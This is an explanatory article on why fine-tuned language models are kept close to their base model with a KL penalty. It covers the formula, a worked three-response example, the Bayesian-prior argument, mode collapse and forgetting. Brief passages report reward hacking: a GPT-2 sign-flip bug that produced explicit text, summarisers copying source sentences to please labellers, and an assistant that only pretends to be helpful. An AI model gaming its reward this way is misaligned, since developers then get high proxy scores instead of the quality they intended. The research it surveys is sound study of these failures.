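# The competing reasons for keeping a fine-tuned model close to its base model

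## What does it mean to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base model?

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model, usually to make it follow instructions, write what people prefer or solve certain kinds of problems. Developers often add a penalty to this training that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from that of the model they started with. The usual version is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the most common change to the training objective in that field. Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 10*, report that many recent recipes leave it out.

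People who use the penalty give at least five reasons for it. All of them lead to the same formula, but they differ on what the penalty protects, and therefore on what should go wrong when a developer removes it.

### Language models and how developers fine-tune them

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. To produce a response, software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. So for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y, written π(y|x). For the purposes of the penalty, two models are close when these distributions are close. The models' parameters matter only through their effect on these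 distributions.

The first distribution comes from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues the text it receives. In Lambert's example, it may follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany. Further training shifts probability towards the responses developers want.

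Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on fixed examples. Developers pair prompts with good responses written by people or other models, and training raises the probability of each token in those responses. Every token counts equally, whether it is part of the answer or filler.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the best. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices and express them as a score. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This training is on-policy, meaning it uses responses sampled from the current model. The score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true reward, the quality that the developers care about.

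Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop but replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs code against its tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) credits DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with showing that this kind of reward can bring out long chains of reasoning without worked examples.

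Researchers call the model under training the policy. The base model is the model as it stood before fine-tuning. It may be fresh from pretraining, or it may already have gone through SFT, since developers usually run these stages one after another. To measure how far the policy drifts, they keep a frozen reference model, usually the base model, in memory next to it. This adds to the memory that training needs, and Wang and colleagues point out that the standard RLHF set-up holds four networks in memory at once. An anchor is any term or rule in training that holds the policy near a reference model, and the KL penalty is the best-known one.

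### KL divergence and the penalised objective

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q compares the probabilities that the two distributions give each response. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's, weighted by P's probabilities, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

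Here π is the policy and π0 is the reference model. The reverse KL, KL(π || π0), averages over the policy's responses. It is large when the policy often writes responses that the reference model would almost never write, but responses that the policy has stopped writing barely affect it. The forward KL, KL(π0 || π), averages over the reference model's responses, so it is large when the policy has stopped writing responses that the reference model often writes.

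The usual penalty is the reverse KL, which is also the easier direction to compute. Training already samples responses from the policy, so the software only has to compute each response's log-probability under both models and subtract, as Lambert explains in the online textbook chapter *Regularization*. This difference is the response's log-ratio. It can be negative for a single response, but its average over many responses estimates the reverse KL.

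Training with the penalty then aims to make the following quantity as large as possible:

J = E[r] − β·KL(π || π0)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's responses and β is a number the developer chooses. A change to the policy that adds one nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β. When β is 0, only the reward counts, and when β is very large, training hardly changes the policy.

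The policy that maximises J has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

This formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the result is also a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior. A response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, however high its reward. Two responses with the same reward keep their odds relative to each other.

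A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.7 and 20. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing these by their sum, Z = 1.69, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.32 to 0.82, at a reverse KL of about 0.30 nats. At β = 0.5, the factors become 1, 7.4 and 403. C, which is rare under the base model, becomes the most common response, the average reward reaches 2.07 and the reverse KL is about 2.2 nats. Halving the penalty weight β therefore multiplies the average reward by about 2.5 and the reverse KL by more than seven.

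With no penalty, the best policy always answers C. It earns the full reward of 3 and has a reverse KL of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because it gives no probability to A or B, which together make up 99% of the base model's answers. At β = 1 this policy would score 3 − 4.6 = −1.6, well below the unchanged base model's 0.32.

The penalty holds C back by the same amount whether C is an excellent answer that the base model rarely produces or a garbled one that the reward model scores too highly.

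### The reasons that the early papers gave

The method began with *Sequence Tutor*, in which Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. They called this "conservative fine-tuning" in the paper's subtitle. Because the rules were an incomplete measure of good music, they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied.

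Training on the rules cut the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost none. A comparison network, trained on the rules with no penalty, wrote notes to which the original network assigned a probability of about 0.026, roughly the result of choosing at random among the 38 options. This is fair evidence that the training had overwritten what came from the songs, but weaker evidence that the music got worse, since the listeners in the study compared only the original network and the penalised ones.

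A second experiment in the same paper, on strings of characters that encode molecules, had a different problem. The network could score well by writing long chains of carbon atoms, which the reward function overrated. The researchers patched the reward function in response.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to dialogue systems and added another reason for it. The system had to learn from a fixed set of recorded conversations and could not try new replies during training. Its estimates of future reward were noisy, and tended to be too high, for replies unlike any in the set. The penalty favoured replies that were realistic and likely to be in the data, and it kept the system from settling on a handful of dull ones.

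The penalty reached large language models and RLHF in 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, in which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They listed several purposes for the penalty. It was meant to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks it also helped define the task, because people judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

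They also printed samples from a model trained without the penalty. Its reward was the score of a classifier that they had trained to recognise positive product reviews, and the model continued a passage about love with strings such as "easily easily easily!". This result does not show which of the purposes mattered. The classifier may have been unreliable on text so unlike a review. But the model's entire task was also to get a high score from the classifier, and that did not require it to write sentences.

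An accident in the same project shows how little the penalty for moving away from the base model constrains content. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. The researchers report that training still favoured natural language, but now also favoured the text that labellers would rate lowest. Labellers had been told to give low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent.

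"Close" is also relative. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a reverse KL of 6 nats in one style task and 10 in the other, for 24-token continuations. At 10 nats, a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the next OpenAI paper in the line, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reference model had already been through SFT on summaries. They wrote that the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, they trained policies at a range of values of β and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With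 heavier optimisation, human preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them.

### Five reasons, and what each predicts

In 2022, Korbak and colleagues wrote that few people understood the motivation for the penalty, even though it was popular. The early papers combine several motives without distinguishing them, and later work has added more. Five are worth distinguishing, and each leads to a different prediction about training without the penalty.

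1. The base model is a prior: it carries information about which responses are sensible that the reward lacks, and the reward should only update it. Without the penalty the policy should collapse onto the few highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a reward that captured human preferences perfectly. In the three-response example, the policy would answer C every time, and B would vanish although it is a decent answer.

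2. The base model has abilities worth keeping. Without the penalty the policy should get worse at tasks that the reward does not touch, even while it improves at the one in training. The name for this loss is forgetting. OpenAI met something like it with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, whose scores on public language benchmarks dropped. Its developers responded by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, as Lambert recounts.

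3. The reward model is accurate only near the base model, because the responses that people compared came from there. Without the penalty the policy should move into text on which the scores are unreliable, and the true reward should stall or fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. New comparisons of the policy's current responses should repair the damage.

4. Distance from the base model lets the policy exploit flaws in the reward. Some flaws lie in the raters or the tests themselves, so that more data of the same kind reproduces them. Without the penalty one should see more reward hacking, which means gaining proxy reward by means that do not raise the true reward, and it should take the form of particular tricks that recur across prompts.

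5. Small departures from the base model are easier to read. An auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning changed has less to examine when the two models are close. Without the penalty the changes should become larger, more scattered and harder to trace to the reward, even if every test score looks good. None of the papers from 2016 to 2020 offers this reason.

One penalty could serve several of these purposes at once, but experiments can distinguish them. If a model trained without the penalty on a flawless reward still goes wrong, the cause can't be an inaccurate reward model or a flaw in the reward. The remaining explanations need separate measurements. Collapse can be measured by the variety of responses to a single prompt, and forgetting by scores on unrelated tasks. Testing readability would require measuring how well an auditor can describe what the training did.

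An inaccurate reward model is hard to distinguish from an exploited flaw, since in both cases the proxy reward rises and the true reward does not. The best clue is whether fresh data fixes the problem. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on summaries, the labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check on accuracy, and the policy trained on news articles came to copy whole sentences from the source 98% of the time. This happened even though the researchers collected new comparisons throughout the run and applied a KL penalty. The reward model had apparently learned the labellers' habits quite well, which points to a flaw in their judgements more than to inaccurate rewards for outputs unlike the base model's.

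Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides another test of why the penalty is needed, because it has no reward model to become inaccurate. If that inaccuracy were the only reason for the penalty, a developer whose program checks answers correctly could remove the penalty without harm. If preventing forgetting is also a reason, training without the penalty should raise mathematics scores but make the model worse at something else.

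## Is the base model a prior that the reward should update?

Korbak and colleagues argue for treating the base model as a prior because training that maximises reward alone makes the model collapse, even when the reward is flawless. The average reward reaches its maximum only when every lower-scoring response has zero probability. In the three-response example, moving one percentage point of probability from B to C adds 0.02 to the average reward, however common C already is, so maximising reward favours this shift until B has zero probability.

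They call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, because a search over every possible response would end at the same policy.

Korbak and colleagues concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one, but they give two reasons for wanting a whole distribution of outputs even then. First, a model's probabilities indicate how uncertain it is, and in larger models these estimates are fairly well calibrated. Second, the most probable output is often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can do much better, for instance by sampling many solutions to a problem and taking the most common answer. These are reasons to keep some distribution, but they don't show that it should be the base model's.

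Collapse is also less certain when many responses tie for the highest reward, as they do when a program marks answers right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy that is always right then earns an average reward of 1, whether it repeats one correct answer or spreads its probability over thousands. The KL penalty breaks the tie by favouring the policy closest to the base model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up in proportion. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, and the optimum of the penalised objective approaches it as β shrinks towards zero.

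### How the penalty turns reward maximisation into inference

Both terms of the penalised objective, J = E[r] − β·KL(π || π0), are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit into a single average:

J = −β · E[ log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/β ]

The last two terms inside the brackets are minus the logarithm of π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). By the definition of the optimal policy π*, that product equals Z·π*(y). Substituting it gives

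J = −β · E[ log π(y) − log π*(y) − log Z ] = β·log Z − β·KL(π || π*)

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the policy. Raising J is therefore the same as lowering KL(π || π*), the policy's divergence from the target. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum. The penalty, KL(π || π0), is a different quantity.

The three-response example confirms this. At β = 1, log Z is 0.52, the highest value that J can take. The unchanged base model scores 0.32 and has a divergence of 0.20 nats from π*. The policy that always answers C scores −1.61 and has a divergence of 2.13 nats. For both policies, the score and the divergence add up to 0.52.

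Calling π* a Bayesian posterior requires reading exp(r/β) as a likelihood, meaning the probability of some evidence given the response. In their appendix, Korbak and colleagues restrict rewards to zero or below and set β to 1, so that exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. Their example is a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With this reward, π* is the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

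The rewards of 0, 1 and 3 fit this scheme if one subtracts 3 from each. This leaves the optimum unchanged because the extra factor cancels in Z. Suppose a rater approves of A 5% of the time, B 14% of the time and C always. The base model writes A so often that A still makes up 41% of the approved responses, with B at 47% and C at 12%. These are the probabilities of the optimum at β = 1. A developer could get the same distribution without training by sampling from the base model and discarding whatever the rater rejects. However, about 92 of every 100 samples would be discarded, which is a good reason to train a policy instead.

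Variational inference means fitting an adjustable distribution to a posterior that cannot be computed directly. Computing π* directly would require Z, a sum over every possible response. With β at 1, J is a lower bound on log Z and the gap between them is exactly KL(π || π*), so training can shrink the gap by raising J, without computing Z. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for any β and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof that justifies variational inference in general. The algebra is sound, and the arguments are about whether "prior" and "likelihood" are the right words for its inputs.

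### Choosing a target and reaching it

According to Korbak and colleagues, the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it separates modelling (writing down the distribution the developer wants) from inference (finding a way to sample from it).

The penalised objective is only one way to define a target. If a chatbot must never swear, the developer can multiply the base model's probability by zero for every text that contains a curse and by one for every other text. The clean texts keep their relative probabilities, so the chatbot's conversation should not otherwise change. For inference, the developer can train a policy towards the target, or leave the model's weights alone and filter its outputs as it generates them.

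Separating the target from the method used to reach it helps developers diagnose failures. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly, the developer needs a different reward if the target was wrong, or a different training method if the target was right but the policy never got near it. This distinction matters a great deal in the later debate over diversity.

Korbak and colleagues then ask whether reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term produces degenerate models. Generative Distributional Control, which is not reinforcement learning, minimises the forward KL from a target distribution and gives results comparable to reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. They conclude that RLHF works because it matches a distribution.

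They also list limitations of their account. It takes the reward model as given, although reward models have exploitable errors and reflect the raters' tastes. It offers little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

The formula for π* partly explains the last of these. Suppose the rewards of the base model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The optimum for a given β then has an average reward σ²/β higher than the base model's, at a reverse KL of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the divergence. But this describes the best available trade-off at each β, and it remains unclear why a single training run should follow it from start to finish.

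### The dispute over whether the penalty is principled

Korbak also posted the argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, where several readers rejected its starting point. One commenter wrote that training should often produce a deterministic policy, because the optimal action is not random and a model should pick the output that looks best given its beliefs. If variety matters, the commenter would build it into the reward. For example, someone who wants several attempts at a problem could reward each attempt for succeeding given that the earlier ones had failed. The commenter thought staying close to web text was a strange way to get ten different samples, and "more of a hack" than a principle.

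Another reader said that a weather forecaster should give probabilities because nobody can predict the weather exactly, but a program that can find the shortest path through a maze should return that path. The program gains nothing by spreading its answers over the ten shortest paths.

Korbak's reply shifted the argument from variety to the information in web text, which contains human knowledge, habits of reasoning and values, and may already be roughly in line with what people want. In that case, training only has to learn a correction, and the reward model only has to work on text that resembles web text. Korbak added that a Bayesian should not trust a reward model blindly. This argument is better than the one from collapse, but it drops the paper's initial assumption that the reward is flawless. It also comes close to the concern that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar text. The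 critic who called closeness a hack still thought, on similar grounds, that the penalty could keep the policy from changing faster than the reward model can follow.

Another commenter defended the penalty for people who want a predictor. They may want to ask a pretrained model what text would come next given some condition, such as the text being accurate. With a pass-or-fail reward and β close to zero, the target is the base model's distribution conditioned on passing. Responses that receive the same reward keep their relative odds from the base model. Without the penalty, training yields some high-scoring policy with no particular relation to the base model's predictions. The commenter also doubted that feedback would ever be good enough for tasks such as telling the truth, and saw closeness to existing data as protection against bad feedback.

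Even the exact posterior may not be the distribution the developer had in mind. If the reward favours helpful replies, a helpful assistant and one that only pretends to be helpful may earn the same reward. The exact posterior then keeps the two in the same proportion as in the base model. A trained network only approximates the posterior and could end up imitating either.

Some readers thought the choice of method hardly mattered, and one expected anything that limits how much the policy changes to work in practice. Korbak answered that early stopping and similar techniques penalise divergence implicitly, and so still update a prior. That stretches the idea rather far, because a developer who stops early keeps the policy near the base model but has not chosen a β and has no particular posterior to aim for.

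Korbak eventually traced the disagreement to what people want a language model to be. Closeness to the base model may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker that acts in the world, but staying close to human knowledge may be valuable in itself for a knowledge base or a common-sense reasoner. The critics seem right that collapse alone does not justify this prior, since an objective can include a preference for variety. The argument from information still holds if the base model's probabilities contain something useful that the reward lacks.

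### When a reward counts as evidence

When the reward r is the log of the probability that a rater approves, Bayes' rule requires β = 1, so the developer can't choose β. Setting β to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as though two independent raters had approved. A developer who consulted only one rater is then counting the same evidence twice. In the three-response example, this raises the probability of C from 12% to 59%.

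Treating the base model as a prior works less neatly for reward models trained on comparisons. In the usual design, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one response to the other. At β = 1, the optimal model's odds between two responses are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by these preference odds. Preference odds measure how consistently people choose a response, but not reliably how much better it is. If 99 people in 100 prefer a response for its slightly neater layout, its odds are multiplied by 99, and a lower β raises that factor to a higher power.

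For a checker that gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is exp(1/β). One can read this ratio as the checker's reliability, or how many times more likely a right answer is to pass than a wrong one. A perfect checker corresponds to a β close to zero, and the posterior is then the filtered model. A checker that passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones has a ratio of 100, which gives a β of about 0.22. This reading requires the checker's mistakes to be random, so it fails for a faulty test that passes the same wrong answer every time.

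Dymetman suggests instead that the developer choose what share of answers should be right, then calculate β from that share and the base model's current accuracy. Reaching 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. A base model that is already right 90% of the time needs no update, so β is infinite. The same β can therefore have very different effects on different base models, which makes experiments that hold it fixed hard to compare.

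In practice, developers often choose β for other reasons. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training to reach a divergence they had picked beforehand, whereas a Bayesian would let the evidence decide how large the update should be. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) more carefully calls exp(R/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the optimum a generalised posterior. That description fits most RLHF better than Bayes' rule in the strict sense. Under it, β sets how much weight the reward gets, and someone still has to choose that weight.

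### Whether the base model's probabilities are beliefs

A prior normally expresses what someone believes before seeing the evidence. A pretrained model's probabilities estimate how often a given text would follow the prompt in data like its training data. If people often repeat a myth in answer to some question, the model may give it a high probability, even though the myth is almost certainly false.

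The posterior then correctly describes what people would have written here, given that a rater approved of it. It is a guide to what is true only as far as the rater's approval depends on truth. If the base model makes a myth more likely than the correct answer and both earn the same reward, the myth stays more likely by the same ratio, which matters for reward hacking.

A base model that has already gone through SFT is a somewhat different prior, because its probabilities also reflect the demonstrations that developers selected. Those probabilities come closer to describing what the developers want, but they still don't represent a belief about which answer is correct.

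A prior can also be too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tests this outside language modelling. It uses a reference policy whose average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varies only how widely the policy's actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL term and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance suffered. With a bell-shaped reference policy, the KL penalty for moving a given distance from the centre grows with the inverse square of the spread, so making the reference one-tenth as wide makes the penalty for the same move a hundred times as large.

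Language models choose among separate tokens, so the numbers will not carry over directly, but the penalty has a similar effect on responses that are very unlikely under the base model. A response with a base probability of one in a million needs a reward advantage of almost 14β to become as likely as one with a base probability near 1. This is appropriate if the base model's probabilities rest on good evidence, but not if the better response is unlikely only because the training data happened to contain few examples of it.

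### Whether the optimum keeps its diversity

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the base model's variety. If the base model gives every response some probability, so does π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this as proof that the policy cannot collapse, but a probability can be above zero and still be far too small to matter.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out how small. Dividing the formula for π* at one response by the same formula at another cancels Z and leaves

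log( π*(y1)/π*(y2) ) = log( π0(y1)/π0(y2) ) + ( r(y1) − r(y2) )/β

If the base model considers two responses equally likely, only their rewards determine which one the fine-tuned model favors. At β = 0.001, reportedly a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The model would almost never produce the second response, even if the difference in reward were only noise in the reward model.

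Two responses with different base probabilities become equally likely at some value of β. In the three-response example, B and C are equally likely at β of about 0.59, which is why B is more likely at β = 1 and C at β = 0.5. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a crossover at β = 0.132, and the more likely response under the trained policy changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

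The last term is zero when two responses earn the same reward, so lowering β does not change their relative odds from those of the base model. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives a similar result for graded rewards, with the reference model's distribution preserved within each reward level. An unusual correct proof therefore never becomes more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues consider this a failure of diversity. Someone who regards the base model as a prior would consider it the correct result, since the checker gives no evidence for preferring either proof.

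Their best-known experiment supports their explanation less than it first appears to. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured. But because the rewards were equal, the optimum should have kept the base model's odds between 1 and 2. The runs that settled on 1 therefore missed the optimum unless those odds were already extreme, and any run that settled on 2 certainly missed it.

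That points to a failure of inference, which is also the diagnosis of Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They regard the filtered model as the right target but the reverse KL as a poor way to approach it. The reverse KL barely penalizes a policy for what it leaves out, so a policy that cannot match the target exactly will tend to cover only part of it.

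They tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the reward is nearly flawless. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. Without a KL penalty, the model became much better at proving a theorem in one attempt, but the base model did better when each had 16 attempts per theorem. On one problem, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

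With a strong penalty (β = 0.1), single-attempt accuracy rose by less, but the model kept roughly the base model's success rate over 256 attempts and failed on only three problems that the base model could solve. This is good evidence for the prediction that removing the penalty narrows the policy even when the reward is reliable. It also counts against the stronger claim that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model, since the unpenalised prover did better when given only one attempt.

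Dymetman, a co-author of that paper, shows how the collapse can happen in an example small enough to compute exactly. The model generates strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. The base model's strings are valid about 35% of the time. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on a single string.

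A policy with the same limited memory could have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but the closest one in forward KL produces valid strings only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. Minimizing the reverse KL therefore sacrificed almost all variety for accuracy, while minimizing the forward KL did nearly the opposite. Limited memory was only part of the problem. When Dymetman gave the policy enough memory to match the target, training at low β still collapsed, because the early steps pushed the policy too hard towards a few valid strings. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely avoided this.

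As a remedy, Kruszewski and colleagues propose a family of divergences that runs from the forward KL to the reverse KL. Settings near the forward end gave the best results of any method they tried when the prover had 256 attempts, while settings near the reverse end matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt. The evidence comes mainly from one task and one model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) similarly argues that researchers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL.

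GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not solve the problem. A forward KL penalty towards the base model produces a different target, but equally rewarded responses still have the same odds relative to each other as they do under the base model.

They instead replace the reward for every response above a quality threshold with one that exactly cancels the differences in base probability, so that all good responses become equally likely in the target distribution. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs then produced both numbers about equally often. The benefit was smaller on open-ended chat prompts, where ordinary GRPO training had hardly reduced the average number of distinct kinds of answer (from 4.01 to 3.96). The new reward raised that average to 4.14 with a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 with a forward one.

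*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of reaching it. With this change, the penalty no longer has to prevent mode collapse and only has to keep the policy near the reference model.

Both proposals put variety into the objective, as the Alignment Forum critic had recommended. But GX-Chen and colleagues' version discards the prior among the good responses. If the checker scores only the final answer, a clear solution and a rambling one with the same answer become equally likely, although the base model may have rightly given the clear one a higher probability.

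### Where the argument for a prior holds

The argument is strongest when the reward covers one narrow requirement and the base model is already good at everything else. For example, a developer who wants a chatbot to stop swearing can reliably detect curses but has no measure of wit, tact or relevance. The base model supplies those qualities, so its distribution with the curses removed is close to what the developer wants.

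The case for treating the base model as a prior is weaker for a hard mathematics problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. If the checker is reliable and the user needs one correct answer, the base model's preference among correct solutions matters little, and its preference for wrong ones not at all. The filtered model, which always succeeds, lies 6.9 nats from the base model on such a problem. With a reward of 1 for success, it scores higher than the unchanged base model only if β is below about 0.14.

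Ordinary RLHF falls in between. Its reward is evidence only in a loose sense, and the right β depends on how much the developer trusts the reward compared with the base model. The base model is most useful as a prior when its mistakes differ from those in the reward. If the raters share the misconceptions of the people who wrote the training text, combining the reward with the prior increases confidence but not accuracy.

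All of this applies to the optimum, but the experiments with Lean and with 1 and 2 suggest that training with a weak penalty or none can end far from the filtered model. A developer can check for this by sampling many responses from the base model, weighting each by exp(r/β), and comparing them with the trained policy's responses. If the policy's responses are much less varied than the weighted sample, the training method needs fixing, and a better reward would not help.

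## Does staying close preserve the model's other abilities?

OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT was an early large-scale test of whether staying close preserves other abilities. After RLHF, the model did worse than GPT-3, its pretrained base model, at answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. These losses appeared even though the training included a KL penalty (β = 0.02).

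The developers compared two remedies on their smallest model. When they raised β, eventually to 2.0, a hundred times the default, the reward fell sharply and the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered. When they instead mixed in pretraining text and gave it enough weight, the losses on both benchmarks disappeared and the reward hardly fell. In the wider comparison, however, models trained with this text still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

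Pretraining text therefore helped more than making the penalty a hundred times stronger. One likely explanation is that the penalty compared the two models only on prompts written for an assistant, while pretraining text contains many passages like those in the benchmarks.

### A small distance goes with little forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) later studied what determines how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. In three experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that already followed instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. In a fourth, they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For SFT, the mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1 and the chemistry answers from GPT-4o. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct outcomes and had no KL penalty.

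The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. Because a model can forget less by learning less, they trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the old tasks.

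Finding the cause required hundreds of runs, so the researchers built a much smaller version of the problem. They trained a three-layer network to recognise clothing and to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so that 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct responses to a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The forward KL from the base model, measured on the digits, predicted this decline with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for. In the language models, the same relation had an R² of 0.71.

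Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the small network. Reverse KL, the quantity in the usual penalty, came close at 0.93, and total variation, another measure of the difference between two distributions, reached 0.80. No measure of change in the network's weights or internal activations exceeded 0.58, so change in the outputs was clearly a better predictor. The gap between the two directions of KL is too small, and the network too simple, to settle which one makes the better penalty.

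A correlation like this could arise because reinforcement learning protects old abilities in some other way and also happens to stay close. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran SFT on labels chosen to keep the network near its base model. The labels came from the filtered model, here the base model without the digits of the wrong parity. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The algorithm mattered only through its effect on the distribution the network learned.

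This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but it was done only on the small network. The researchers say they cannot explain why a shift on the new task disturbs old abilities. The results also don't directly support an explicit penalty, since the language models that kept their abilities were trained without one.

### Why on-policy training can stay close without a penalty

Many policies can be equally good at a new task but very different distances from the base model. Suppose the base model gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, as in the earlier example, but a checker now passes both B and C. If someone else's demonstrations all happen to use C, SFT pulls the policy towards always answering C, which is a reverse KL of 4.6 nats from the base model. On-policy training starts from what the model already writes, so at first it reinforces B 29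 times as often as C. If B and C stay in that proportion, the policy ends with B at 97% and C at 3%, which is also always right but only 1.2 nats from the base model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for right-or-wrong rewards. They treat each training step as two operations:

1. Sample from the current policy and keep only the correct responses. Of all the distributions that are always right, this gives the one with the smallest reverse KL from the current policy.
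2. Adjust the policy to fit the responses that remain.

Under three conditions, repeating these steps leads to the always-right policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model, among those the network can represent. The available policies must form an exponential family (a class of distributions with convenient geometry), at least one of them must always be right, and the errors in the second step must add up to a finite total. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family.

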